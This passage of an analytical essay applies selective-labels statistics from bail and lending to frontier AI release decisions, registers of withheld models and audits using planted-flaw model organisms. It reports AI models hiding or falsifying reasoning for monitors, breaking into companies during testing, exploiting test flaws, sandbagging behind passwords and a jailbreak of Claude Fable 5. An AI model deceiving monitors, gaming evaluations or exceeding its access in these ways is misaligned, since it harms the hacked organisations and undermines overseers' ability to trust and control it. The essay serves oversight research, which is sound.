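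That number is just inside the bounds, but it is hard to believe because it implies that 95% of the people whom even the lenient judges detained would have failed to return. The 35% is the failure rate for the extra defendants that lenient judges release, but the formula applies it to everyone. This is right only if, among defendants with the same record, a lenient judge raises the chance of release by an amount unrelated to hidden risk. In practice, judges probably agree about the safest and the most dangerous people and differ mainly about those in between. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong, so they also derive bounds and show how to train a classifier that works reasonably well anywhere within them. They regard contraction as a heuristic. D'Amour credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving on such heuristics, and with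 trying their methods in a real criminal justice setting.

Even the more modest reading of the 35% assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus some others. An example in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, about judges deciding whether people are liable for negligence, shows how badly this assumption can fail when judges differ in skill. The first judge correctly holds 570 of 600 negligent people liable and wrongly holds 20 of 400 careful people liable. The third judge holds only 330 of the negligent people liable, but 180 of the careful ones. The first judge looks harsher because he finds 80 more people liable overall, yet he is much easier on careful people.

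Now suppose that a finding of liability raises a careful person's chance of future negligence from 10% to 20% and has no effect on negligent people. The first judge wrongly blames 160 fewer careful people, which prevents 16 future cases of negligence. A researcher comparing the two judges would see 80 more findings of liability and 16 fewer cases of negligence, and might conclude that holding people liable makes them more careful, although in this example it never does. The bounds in the table above don't have this weakness, because they require only that the caseloads be comparable.

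### Limiting how different refused cases can be

Rambachan and colleagues offer a compromise between worst-case bounds and reject inference. The evaluator states a limit on how far refused and approved people with the same recorded information may differ, then calculates every answer consistent with that limit:

true risk = risk among the approved + share refused × hidden difference

The evaluator can set the limit as a multiple of the approved applicants' risk. If the refused are between 1 and 2 times as likely to default as similar approved applicants, the hidden difference is between zero and the approved applicants' own risk. A multiple of exactly 1 gives the simplest kind of reject inference, and no limit gives the worst-case bounds. The evaluator can report results for several limits and let readers decide which is plausible.

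They applied this to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Without any assumptions about the unfunded applicants, the default rate for all applications could be anywhere from 0.7% to about 67%. If the unfunded applicants had similar records to the funded ones and were one to two times as likely to default, the range would be 2.0% to 3.3%.

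Rambachan and colleagues built a credit score from funded loans and measured its quality by AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. If funded and unfunded applicants with the same records are equally likely to default, the AUC is 0.637. If the unfunded applicants are up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be between 0.575 and 0.705, so a bank that reported only 0.637 would hide most of the uncertainty.

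The limit also affects who would get a loan. The researchers compared the ordinary score with a cautious one that allows for the possibility that unfunded applicants are up to twice as risky. If the bank funded only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, the two scores would produce different decisions on 10.1% of all applications.

Some conclusions hold even under a fairly loose limit on how much unfunded applicants' default risk can differ from that of similar funded applicants. The ordinary score's average error was 24% larger for funded applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. This gap could disappear across all applications only if the limit allowed unfunded applicants to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

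The lower limit in this analysis is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that unfunded applicants are never safer than similar funded ones. The unfunded group includes people whom the bank approved but who turned the loan down, some of whom may have had a better offer from another bank. These people could easily be the safest applicants.

A limit that seems generous can also be far too tight. Rule A's approved candidates are unacceptable 5.3% of the time. If we assumed that its withheld candidates were at most twice as likely to be unacceptable, we would put its false approval rate between 61% and 76%. The true rate is 20%, because the withheld candidates are nearly 13 times as likely to be unacceptable. The better a rule separates acceptable cases from unacceptable ones, the more its withheld cases differ from its approved ones, so a tight limit can overstate a good rule's false approval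 rate.

The Australian analysis reduces this problem by comparing people with the same records, but that requires some approved people with every kind of record. This is plausible when loan officers use their judgement or applicants can decline an offer. The comparison fails when a rule refuses everyone below a fixed score, because no approved people have records like those of the people refused. Anyone using such a rule would need to approve some people at random before setting a sensible limit.

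### Finding a better rule without the missing outcomes

A developer can sometimes prove that one rule is better than another without knowing either rule's error rates. Suppose the developer revises Rule A so that it withholds the 4 bad candidates and 1 good one it used to approve, and approves 2 it used to withhold. Rule A made 4 errors on these 7 candidates, plus one for each of the 2 withheld candidates that was acceptable. The revised rule makes 1 error, plus one for each of those 2 that was unacceptable. Even if both were unacceptable, the revised rule makes 3 errors and Rule A makes 4. The other 22 candidates that Rule A withheld don't affect the comparison, because the revised rule withholds them too.

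*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops this idea for rules that affect two groups. It looks for an alternative rule that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap between their approval rates. Such alternatives matter in American employment law, where a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well.

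Missing outcomes could follow endless patterns, but the paper proves that it is enough to check the one in which every missing outcome matches the current rule's prediction. That pattern is the most favourable to the current rule, so an alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups under it also does so under every other pattern. The paper also shows how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement for whichever group gains less.

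If no alternative passes this test, the current rule might be as good as possible, but it might also be poor in a way the data can't reveal. The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes and counts a mistaken approval and a mistaken refusal as equally bad. It also requires every kind of case to include some people with known good outcomes and some with known bad ones, which excludes defendants whom no judge releases. Under the stronger assumption that refused and approved people with the same records are alike, the paper gives an exact answer for any weighting of the two errors. The October 2026 draft contains the proofs, but the software and the first applications to real data are still in development.

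## What the record of frontier AI releases shows

Courts and banks decide thousands of cases a year, so researchers can compare one judge or loan officer with another. The companies that build the most capable AI models make only a handful of release decisions each year, and they publish details of some of them. Like a case report of a rare disease, a single release decision can show that something happens, and sometimes why, but not how often.

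### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its permissions, and it fell short in how it told users about its work. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within those limits and "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra did better on laziness than earlier models.

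Jain's statement included no scores or pass mark. The word "quite" suggests a narrow failure. As with Rule A, many candidates that fail narrowly may be acceptable, and whether to withhold them depends on the harm from each kind of error. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI weighed those harms.

Reporters disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. CBS News wrote that the company had chosen not to release the model, while Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay. The difference matters to an evaluator, who may eventually see how a delayed model performs in public use but won't if the model is cancelled. Customers still had the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release at the start of September, so if withholding the new model was a mistake, they would have lost only the difference between the two models.

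### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-2

Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview is much better documented. On 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. Anthropic instead gave partners limited access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models.

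The partners' use of the model provides some outcomes, but Anthropic chose those partners because it trusted them. It withheld the model from wider release because of how attackers might use it, and a trial among defenders can't show what attackers would do.

The public did eventually see the outcome of releasing one famous withheld model. According to *Mythical monster* (2026), an article about Mythos, OpenAI declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, but released it later that year. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and now Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the world needed time to prepare. Neither GPT-2 nor the far more powerful models that came after it caused a catastrophe.

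We would expect GPT-2's delayed release to be harmless if the delay was unnecessary, but also if people had used the time to prepare. The harmless release therefore doesn't show that the delay was a mistake, though many people would conclude that it was. It does show that withholding GPT-2 for good would have been wrong, but we can't tell from it what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model several months earlier.

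### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, went offline in June 2026, after its release. On the seventh day, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the Trump administration would let the model return once Anthropic had fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round its safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the fix was impossible. He argued that a model that is good at writing secure code also knows what insecure code looks like, so Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or remove much of the model's ability to program.

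The episode could count as either kind of error. If the requirement was that nobody could bypass the safeguards this way, the original release was a false approval. If Mowshowitz was right that every capable coding model has the same weakness, and the model's benefits justified accepting it, the release was correct and the suspension was a wrongful withholding. What happened after the release doesn't settle which error occurred, because the two sides disagree about what makes a model acceptable.

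AI companies seldom define precisely how much risk they will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established risk management calls for setting such criteria at the planning stage, before anyone assesses the risk. Without criteria set in advance, a company can decide after an incident whether the model had met its standard.

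### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Headlines on 30 November said that Anthropic had delayed its latest model. They were based on an essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed new AI laws and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken. News reports of the essay describe three different delays:

- Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.
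- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to training, according to both WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead reported a six-week delay to a public release. A count of withheld models based on headlines could therefore have included one model too many.

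Only the pause on general releases belongs in a record of release decisions. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, so the candidate that failed was a model together with its safeguards. The same model could become acceptable without further training if the classifiers improved. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't name the models, describe the standard or say how far the classifiers fell short of it.

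Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause can't have covered everything new. It also argues that outsiders can't check the training delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. But there is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had already said in a 26 October investor filing that it was delaying a model's initial training by more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk.

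Even if the delay was real, it may have had little effect. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would push back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He used his group's forecasting model, which he thinks slightly understates the effect.

### Withheld models still have outcomes

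A withheld AI model can do harm while its developer tests or uses it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said the models were difficult or impossible to control in some tests. They described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

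These sources were anonymous, and employees who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. The article doesn't give test results that would let readers judge for themselves. But an Anthropic spokesperson said on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and several incidents in 2026 support this.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Mills, the models were unreleased, so the harm to Hugging Face came from models OpenAI had not approved for release.

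Three other companies disclosed similar incidents over the next two months. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after a mistake in the set-up of a security test gave it internet access. Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, by guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in public files in the other two. Some of these models may already have been released, but the harm came from testing them.

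This list may be incomplete. Google disclosed its incidents in September, about four months after they happened and only after a newspaper asked about them. Anthropic found its own by reviewing old records. A company that searched less thoroughly would appear to have a better safety record.

Withheld models can also do a great deal of good. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that the company used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

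All this changes the expected loss. The earlier examples assumed that correctly withholding a bad model did no harm. Suppose instead that it does 1 unit of harm because the developer keeps using the model internally. A false approval still does 5 units of harm, and a wrongful withholding 1. Rule A's 16 correct withholdings then add 16 units, raising its total loss from 28 to 44. Withholding every candidate would now lose 100 units instead of 80, which is no better than releasing them all.

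Wrongly withholding a good model might do less than 1 unit of harm, because the developer's staff still benefit from it. Harm during testing happens before the release decision, so even a rule that withholds every model can't prevent it.

### A model that comes back changed

When a company delays a model, alters it and then releases it, the release is weak evidence of whether the delay was justified. If OpenAI retrains GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its limits and the new version works well, the original may still have been unacceptable. The new version is a different candidate, so its acceptability and its chance of passing the tests by luck may both differ from the original's.

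Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. But the model Anthropic then released was Mythos 5, and its record can't show how Mythos Preview would have behaved in public. A model can also change without retraining, as when a company adds a better misuse classifier.

Counting only each model's final status would hide the decisions to withhold a model. Suppose a developer submits ten models, approves six immediately, and alters the other four before resubmitting and approving them. It has approved all ten models but only ten of fourteen submissions, and the true status of the four versions it withheld is unknown.

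### Why the cases don't give an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires a list of all the candidates, and no such list exists for frontier models. It isn't even clear which models belong on it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August risk report, describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and for internal use only. A second internal model was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even within the company. It isn't clear whether either model failed a test for release or whether Anthropic ever considered releasing it. If nobody submitted them for release, counting them as withheld candidates would make the company look stricter than it is.

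Without a count of withheld models, we can't even calculate the worst-case bounds from the previous section. Suppose outsiders know that a company has released ten models, nine of them sound. Its success rate among approved models is 90% no matter how many it withheld. If it withheld three others, its false approval rate is at least 25% and its wrongful withholding rate is at most 25%. If it withheld 30, the false approval rate could be as low as 3% and the wrongful withholding rate as high as 77%.

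The rules behind the decisions also change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing mainly that overall risk depends on every developer and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Its decisions before and after that date are therefore evidence about different rules.

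Other companies' rules are often too vague to test. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. They concluded that the policies make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. If a company with such a policy withholds a model, outsiders can't tell whether the policy required it or executives simply chose to.

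### What companies have to publish

The law requires more public information about released models than about withheld ones. The table shows when a developer must report on a particular model or on its internal use of models.

| Source of the duty | What triggers a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, public reports | "Before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" | The public |
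| California's SB 53, internal use | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally summarised every three months | A state agency |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "before placing a model on the market" | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 also requires a public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, so California too treats an altered model as a new case. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. Anthropic's arrangement with its Glasswing partners would probably count. Shelving a finished model would not, so the public may learn much less about a shelved model than about one released to a few companies.

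New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after all the decisions described here. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set out what a developer must do "before deploying a frontier model", and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

These laws partly cover unreleased models. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy that covers internal use, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The public can therefore read a company's general rules for internal models. But the assessments that show how the company applied those rules go to the state's emergency services office, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

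Companies can choose to publish more. Under the current version of its policy, Anthropic issues Risk Reports that assess its AI systems as a whole, which is how the public learned of Model 2 even though it was not released. The first of these reports has a redacted appendix, and Anthropic decides what to leave out. When companies don't publish, outsiders depend on journalists. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

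The public record therefore leans heavily towards approvals. The withheld models in it aren't representative either, since they tend to be flagship models that attract reporters or that companies have a reason to discuss. A smaller model that a company quietly dropped after a poor test result would probably leave no trace.

Amodei has proposed moving the trigger earlier. In a passage Lifland quotes and supports, he says companies should have to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and should publicly disclose serious incidents the model causes. Outsiders would then learn more about unreleased models that turned out to be dangerous. But if companies had to publish only incidents, outsiders still wouldn't learn about good models that were wrongly withheld, so withheld models as a group would look worse than they are.

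## How to evaluate a frontier AI release rule across all its outcomes

Outsiders can't work out a frontier developer's error rates from the public record, but the developer or an auditor with access to its models and files could estimate them. A workable evaluation has five steps. Nobody appears to have carried out all five on a frontier release rule, so the table also gives each step's source.

| Step | Basis |
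|---|---|
| Fix the rule, the meaning of "unacceptable" and the cost of each error in advance | Published guidance on thresholds; the costs are an inference from drug approval |
| Record every candidate, test result and decision | Published guidance on test reports; the full register is an inference from drug regulation |
| Apply the rule to models whose status is known | Published experiments on auditors and automated checks, though not on a company's whole release rule |
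| Check withheld models further by safe means | An inference from medical screening, using published testing tools |
| Report both error rates with intervals, beside the success rate among releases | Published for small AI systems; an inference for frontier models |

### Settling the terms before testing

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise testers to start from the decision the results will inform. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure from the inside. The official first settles who will read the results, then which attackers and targets matter, then which of the system's abilities would make the difference to an attack, and finally how much of that ability is too much. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on this threshold while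 the test is being designed, because a dispute then does much less damage than one over the final results.

The definition of "unacceptable" also has to be specific enough that a more thorough check could later show whether a model meets it, such as "acts outside its permissions in more than 1 in 1,000 long coding tasks" rather than "poses severe risk." The two sides in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 had no such definition.

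A rough estimate of the harm from a bad release is often enough to choose between two rules, even if, as developers may object, nobody can give an exact figure. Rule A does less harm than the stricter Rule B whenever a false approval is less than about 17 times as bad as a wrongful withholding. A developer that puts the ratio between 3 and 15 can therefore choose Rule A without narrowing that range.

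*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) also proposes requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and have outside experts review them. One such assumption is that if a model fails a practice task, it can't do the dangerous task that the practice task stands for. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to be able to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions, and they think many of those assumptions can't currently be justified. Applied strictly to highly capable models, their proposal could withhold nearly all of them, including the good ones. That may be the right choice if the possible harm is large enough, but its supporters should acknowledge that such a rule has a very high wrongful withholding rate.

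If executives make the final decision, they are part of the rule. An evaluation that includes only the automated tests can't measure how often executives overrule them.

### A register of candidates

The developer should open a register entry when a candidate model enters testing. If it waits until the decision, a model that staff drop after a bad result will never appear in the register. Each entry should record the model version, its safeguards, the access the developer is considering (internal, partners or public), the test results, the decision and the reason for it. A delay or a restriction to a few partners counts as a decision. When a candidate comes back in a changed form, it gets a new entry linked to the old one.

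OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says a test report should describe, among other things, the exact system tested, the tools and computing budget it had, and how the testers looked for misleading results. These details can reverse a release decision. When the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.4, the model was first estimated to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that it had exploited flaws in some of the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once those successes were excluded. A rule that withheld models above 10 hours would have blocked GPT-5.4 based on the first estimate but allowed its release based on the second.

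Test budgets also affect results. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%. If a developer withholds a model, alters it and retests it on a smaller budget, readers need to see both budgets in the register to judge whether a lower score came from a safer model or from the smaller budget.

Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards already require organisations to record and report what they do at each stage. Publishing what happened to the candidates that failed is less familiar.

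### How the FDA came to publish its refusals

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* listing the problems. For most of its history, the agency treated these letters as confidential, so investors and doctors relied on what companies chose to announce.

In a 2015 BMJ paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read the letters, compared 61 of them from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13, the press release included none of the letter's statements. The press releases included 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, and only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

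In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters in which it had refused to approve drugs. It had later approved all of those drugs, so someone who read only these letters might conclude that refused drugs always turn out to be good enough. In September it added 89 letters about applications it had not approved, and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them.

The precedent only partly fits AI. The FDA writes its letters about other companies' products, whereas an AI developer that withholds its own model would be describing its own decision, as the drug companies did in their press releases. The BMJ study is a good reason to have an outside auditor check the register against the developer's files. A letter also gives the reasons for a refusal but doesn't show that the refusal was correct.

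Developers may reply that a public register would give away commercial secrets or help attackers. The FDA blacks out trade secrets before it publishes. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) suggests telling the public only whether a model crossed a threshold, and giving the full methods and results to a government body in confidence. A public entry could then record that a developer withheld a model in March for exceeding its limit on hacking ability, without describing what the model could do. Entries could appear after a delay if even the model's existence is sensitive.

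### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can get around the problem of not knowing whether a model is flawed by training a flaw into it on purpose. They call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Since they know which models have the flaw, they can count how many of those an auditor misses.

In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model with a hidden tendency to exploit its reward system, and three found the tendency. The experiment used a single flawed model, so we can't infer from it how often auditors would find other flaws.

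In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 flawed models from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They made four versions for each of 14 flaws, combining two ways of teaching the flaw with two ways of training the model not to confess. One flaw makes the model praise the work of Anthropic researchers but treat everybody else normally. Another makes it invent citations about AI safety.

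An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the flaw, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, in which another AI model wrote varied passages for the flawed model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. The altered models often output false confessions, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

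These averages combine flaws with very different detection rates. Using conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 investigations, but undue deference to users in only 17 of 64. An error rate measured this way depends heavily on which flaws the testers plant, and running more investigations of the same 14 flaws wouldn't reduce that dependence.

The failure rate isn't a false approval rate, because the agent had to name the flaw, while a release rule needs only some good reason to withhold the model. All 56 models had a planted flaw and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the test also doesn't measure wrongful withholding and wouldn't penalize an auditor for flagging every model.

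### Adding models without flaws

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project led by AISI, included sound models as well as models that sandbagged. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which performed worse unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

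It got one of the five models right, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models, mostly because their odd habits looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the missed sandbagger but still got only two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates. Still, three false alarms out of three give an exact lower limit of 29% on the wrongful withholding rate, which is a poor result for a method that might decide whether to release a model.

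To get larger samples, we have to look at simpler candidates than frontier AI models. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that check AI-written scientific code. Eight AI models each reviewed 47 changes with a planted defect and 69 without one. The model the project chose caught 46 of the 47 defects, but also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes (58%). A test using only defective code would have missed these wrong rejections and made the reviewer look nearly perfect.

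Most of the reviewers' objections to the sound changes pointed to real weaknesses, usually in the accompanying tests, so whether those rejections were errors depends on what the project counts as acceptable code. AI models without a planted flaw would raise the same difficulty, because they can still have other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues mention this about their starting model.

### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

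Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small and readable part of the model, whereas a flaw that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how they planted the flaw. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its flaw from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

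Planted flaws can also be harder to find than ones that arise naturally. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to hide an ability, so those models did not need to reason about hiding it. A model that came to sandbag on its own might reveal that it is doing so in its reasoning.

A third problem is that planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no. The model in the paper's example could no longer explain its answer at all. Across the 80, conversation quality was 86% of the original model's, and written reasoning scored only 47% on a measure of how hard it was to distinguish from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, one method of reading a model's internal activity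 improved most on the models that had recovered most. An audit method that fails on damaged models might therefore do better on undamaged ones.

Their remedy is to blend the flawed model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

A smaller q gives a more natural model with a weaker flaw. The researchers also recommend checking each model's general knowledge, conversation and naturalness as well as its flaw. None of the eleven earlier projects they reviewed measured everything on their list.

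The evidence is less encouraging for flaws that nobody planted. In its review of the 2026 incidents in which Claude models hacked real organisations, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts that audits of planted flaws have often gone well, but thinks it is unclear how far this success extends to real models.

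A model with a natural flaw discovered after release would make a good test case. Anthropic has added tests for behaviour it missed in an earlier model, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Its new rule would probably block that model's release, but only because someone wrote the test with that model in mind. A fairer evaluation would apply the rule as it stood before anyone knew about the flaw. Developers could collect such cases, each with the earlier version of the rule, though no one seems to have published a collection.

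### A rule that approves 2 of 30 flawed models

Suppose testers plant flaws in 30 models and the release rule approves 2 of them. The estimated false approval rate is 2/30, or 6.7%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 22.1%.

The developer therefore can't claim a false approval rate below 5%. To support that claim with 95% confidence, it would need to test the rule on 59 flawed models with no approvals, or on 124 with 2 approvals. Making that many is feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 flawed models for one project. This partly answers the objection that developers release too few models to measure anything.

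The interval assumes that the 30 cases are independent. If the testers planted each of ten flaws in three models, the results for the same flaw would tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between those results, the 30 models provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. One approval out of 15 gives an interval of 0.2% to 32%.

The interval also doesn't cover kinds of flaw that the testers didn't plant. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) gives an example from a small system that uses AI to audit websites. Its release gate withheld all 16 sets of results with planted faults and released all 16 sound ones. The exact upper limit on the false approval rate would be about 21%. The researchers then noticed a kind of fault that they hadn't included, in which an answer cited too few or too many pieces of evidence. The same gate released all 8 sets that had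 it. The researchers had already rightly declined to infer an error rate for real use from the 16 successes.

Real unacceptable candidates may have flaws unlike the planted ones. A developer can allow for this by guessing what share have similar flaws. Suppose the share is 70%, and the rule approves 6.7% of the candidates in that group. It might approve none or all of the other 30%, so the overall false approval rate is between about 5% and 35%. The range depends on a guess, but reporting it is more honest than quoting 6.7% for all unacceptable candidates.

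Finally, the 2 out of 30 result doesn't measure how the rule treats good models. If the testers also submit 30 models without planted flaws and the rule withholds 6, the wrongful withholding rate is 20%, with an interval of 8% to 39%. The success rate among releases still depends on the share of the developer's candidates that are acceptable. With these two error rates, it would be 92% if half were acceptable and 57% if one in ten were.

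### Developers that know the rule

A developer that knows the rule can train its models to pass it. But outsiders cannot evaluate a secret rule, so it is better to publish the rule and hide the test cases.

The AISI game suggests how to do this. One team made the models, a second examined them without knowing which were flawed, and a referee enforced the terms. To test a release rule, an independent team could plant flaws in copies of the developer's latest model, mix them with clean copies and submit them all under neutral names. The developer's reviewers would then treat them like any other candidate. Outsiders don't have the weights of a frontier model, so they would need the developer's help to train the copies, and someone would have to keep the reviewers from learning which copies were flawed. This proposal is an inference from a much smaller exercise.

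The testers also need new flaws each time. Sheshadri and colleagues have released all 56 of their models, which is useful for research, but a developer could tune its tests on them and then report a high detection rate. The team used 12 of the 56 to develop its tools, and its reported averages seem to include those 12, so they may slightly overstate how well the tools work. In the website example, the researchers fixed their gate, which then withheld all 8 sets with the new fault. This showed that the repair worked, but not that the gate would catch other unforeseen faults.

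### Testing before and after safeguards

A frontier candidate is usually a model together with its safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test it both without these safeguards and with them. They describe four possible outcomes:

| | Refuses dangerous requests with safeguards | Often complies with safeguards |
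|---|---|---|
| Little dangerous ability without safeguards | Low risk even if the safeguards fail | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model |
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | May be safe as a monitored service, but not with its weights public | Not ready for any release |

Suppose two models each complete 12 of 200 harmful tasks with their safeguards on. A developer that tested only the finished products would see no difference between them. Without safeguards, Model X completes 120 tasks and Model Y still completes 12, so X's safeguards block 90% of the harmful tasks it could otherwise complete, while Y's have no measurable effect. If an attacker bypasses the safeguards, X's completion rate rises from 6% to 60% and Y's stays at 6%.

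The same comparison on harmless requests shows how many useful answers the safeguards block. If X answers 190 of 200 ordinary security questions without safeguards and 150 with them, the safeguards block about a fifth of its useful answers. These are also wrongful withholdings, but of single answers rather than whole models.

Testing with and without safeguards also helps show what changed when a delayed model is resubmitted. If the model now completes only 4 harmful tasks with safeguards but still completes 120 without them, the safeguards improved but the underlying model did not. The November 2026 pause at Anthropic concerned safeguards of this sort.

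Bowen and colleagues tried a version of this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated what each model knew from multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models hardly ever refused. They then asked 39 openly dangerous questions. GPT-4o complied with about half, and the other three each complied with 10% to 15%. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% on the multiple-choice questions, so they differed mainly in their safeguards. With only 39 questions, the figures are rough, and Bowen and colleagues offer them as an illustration.

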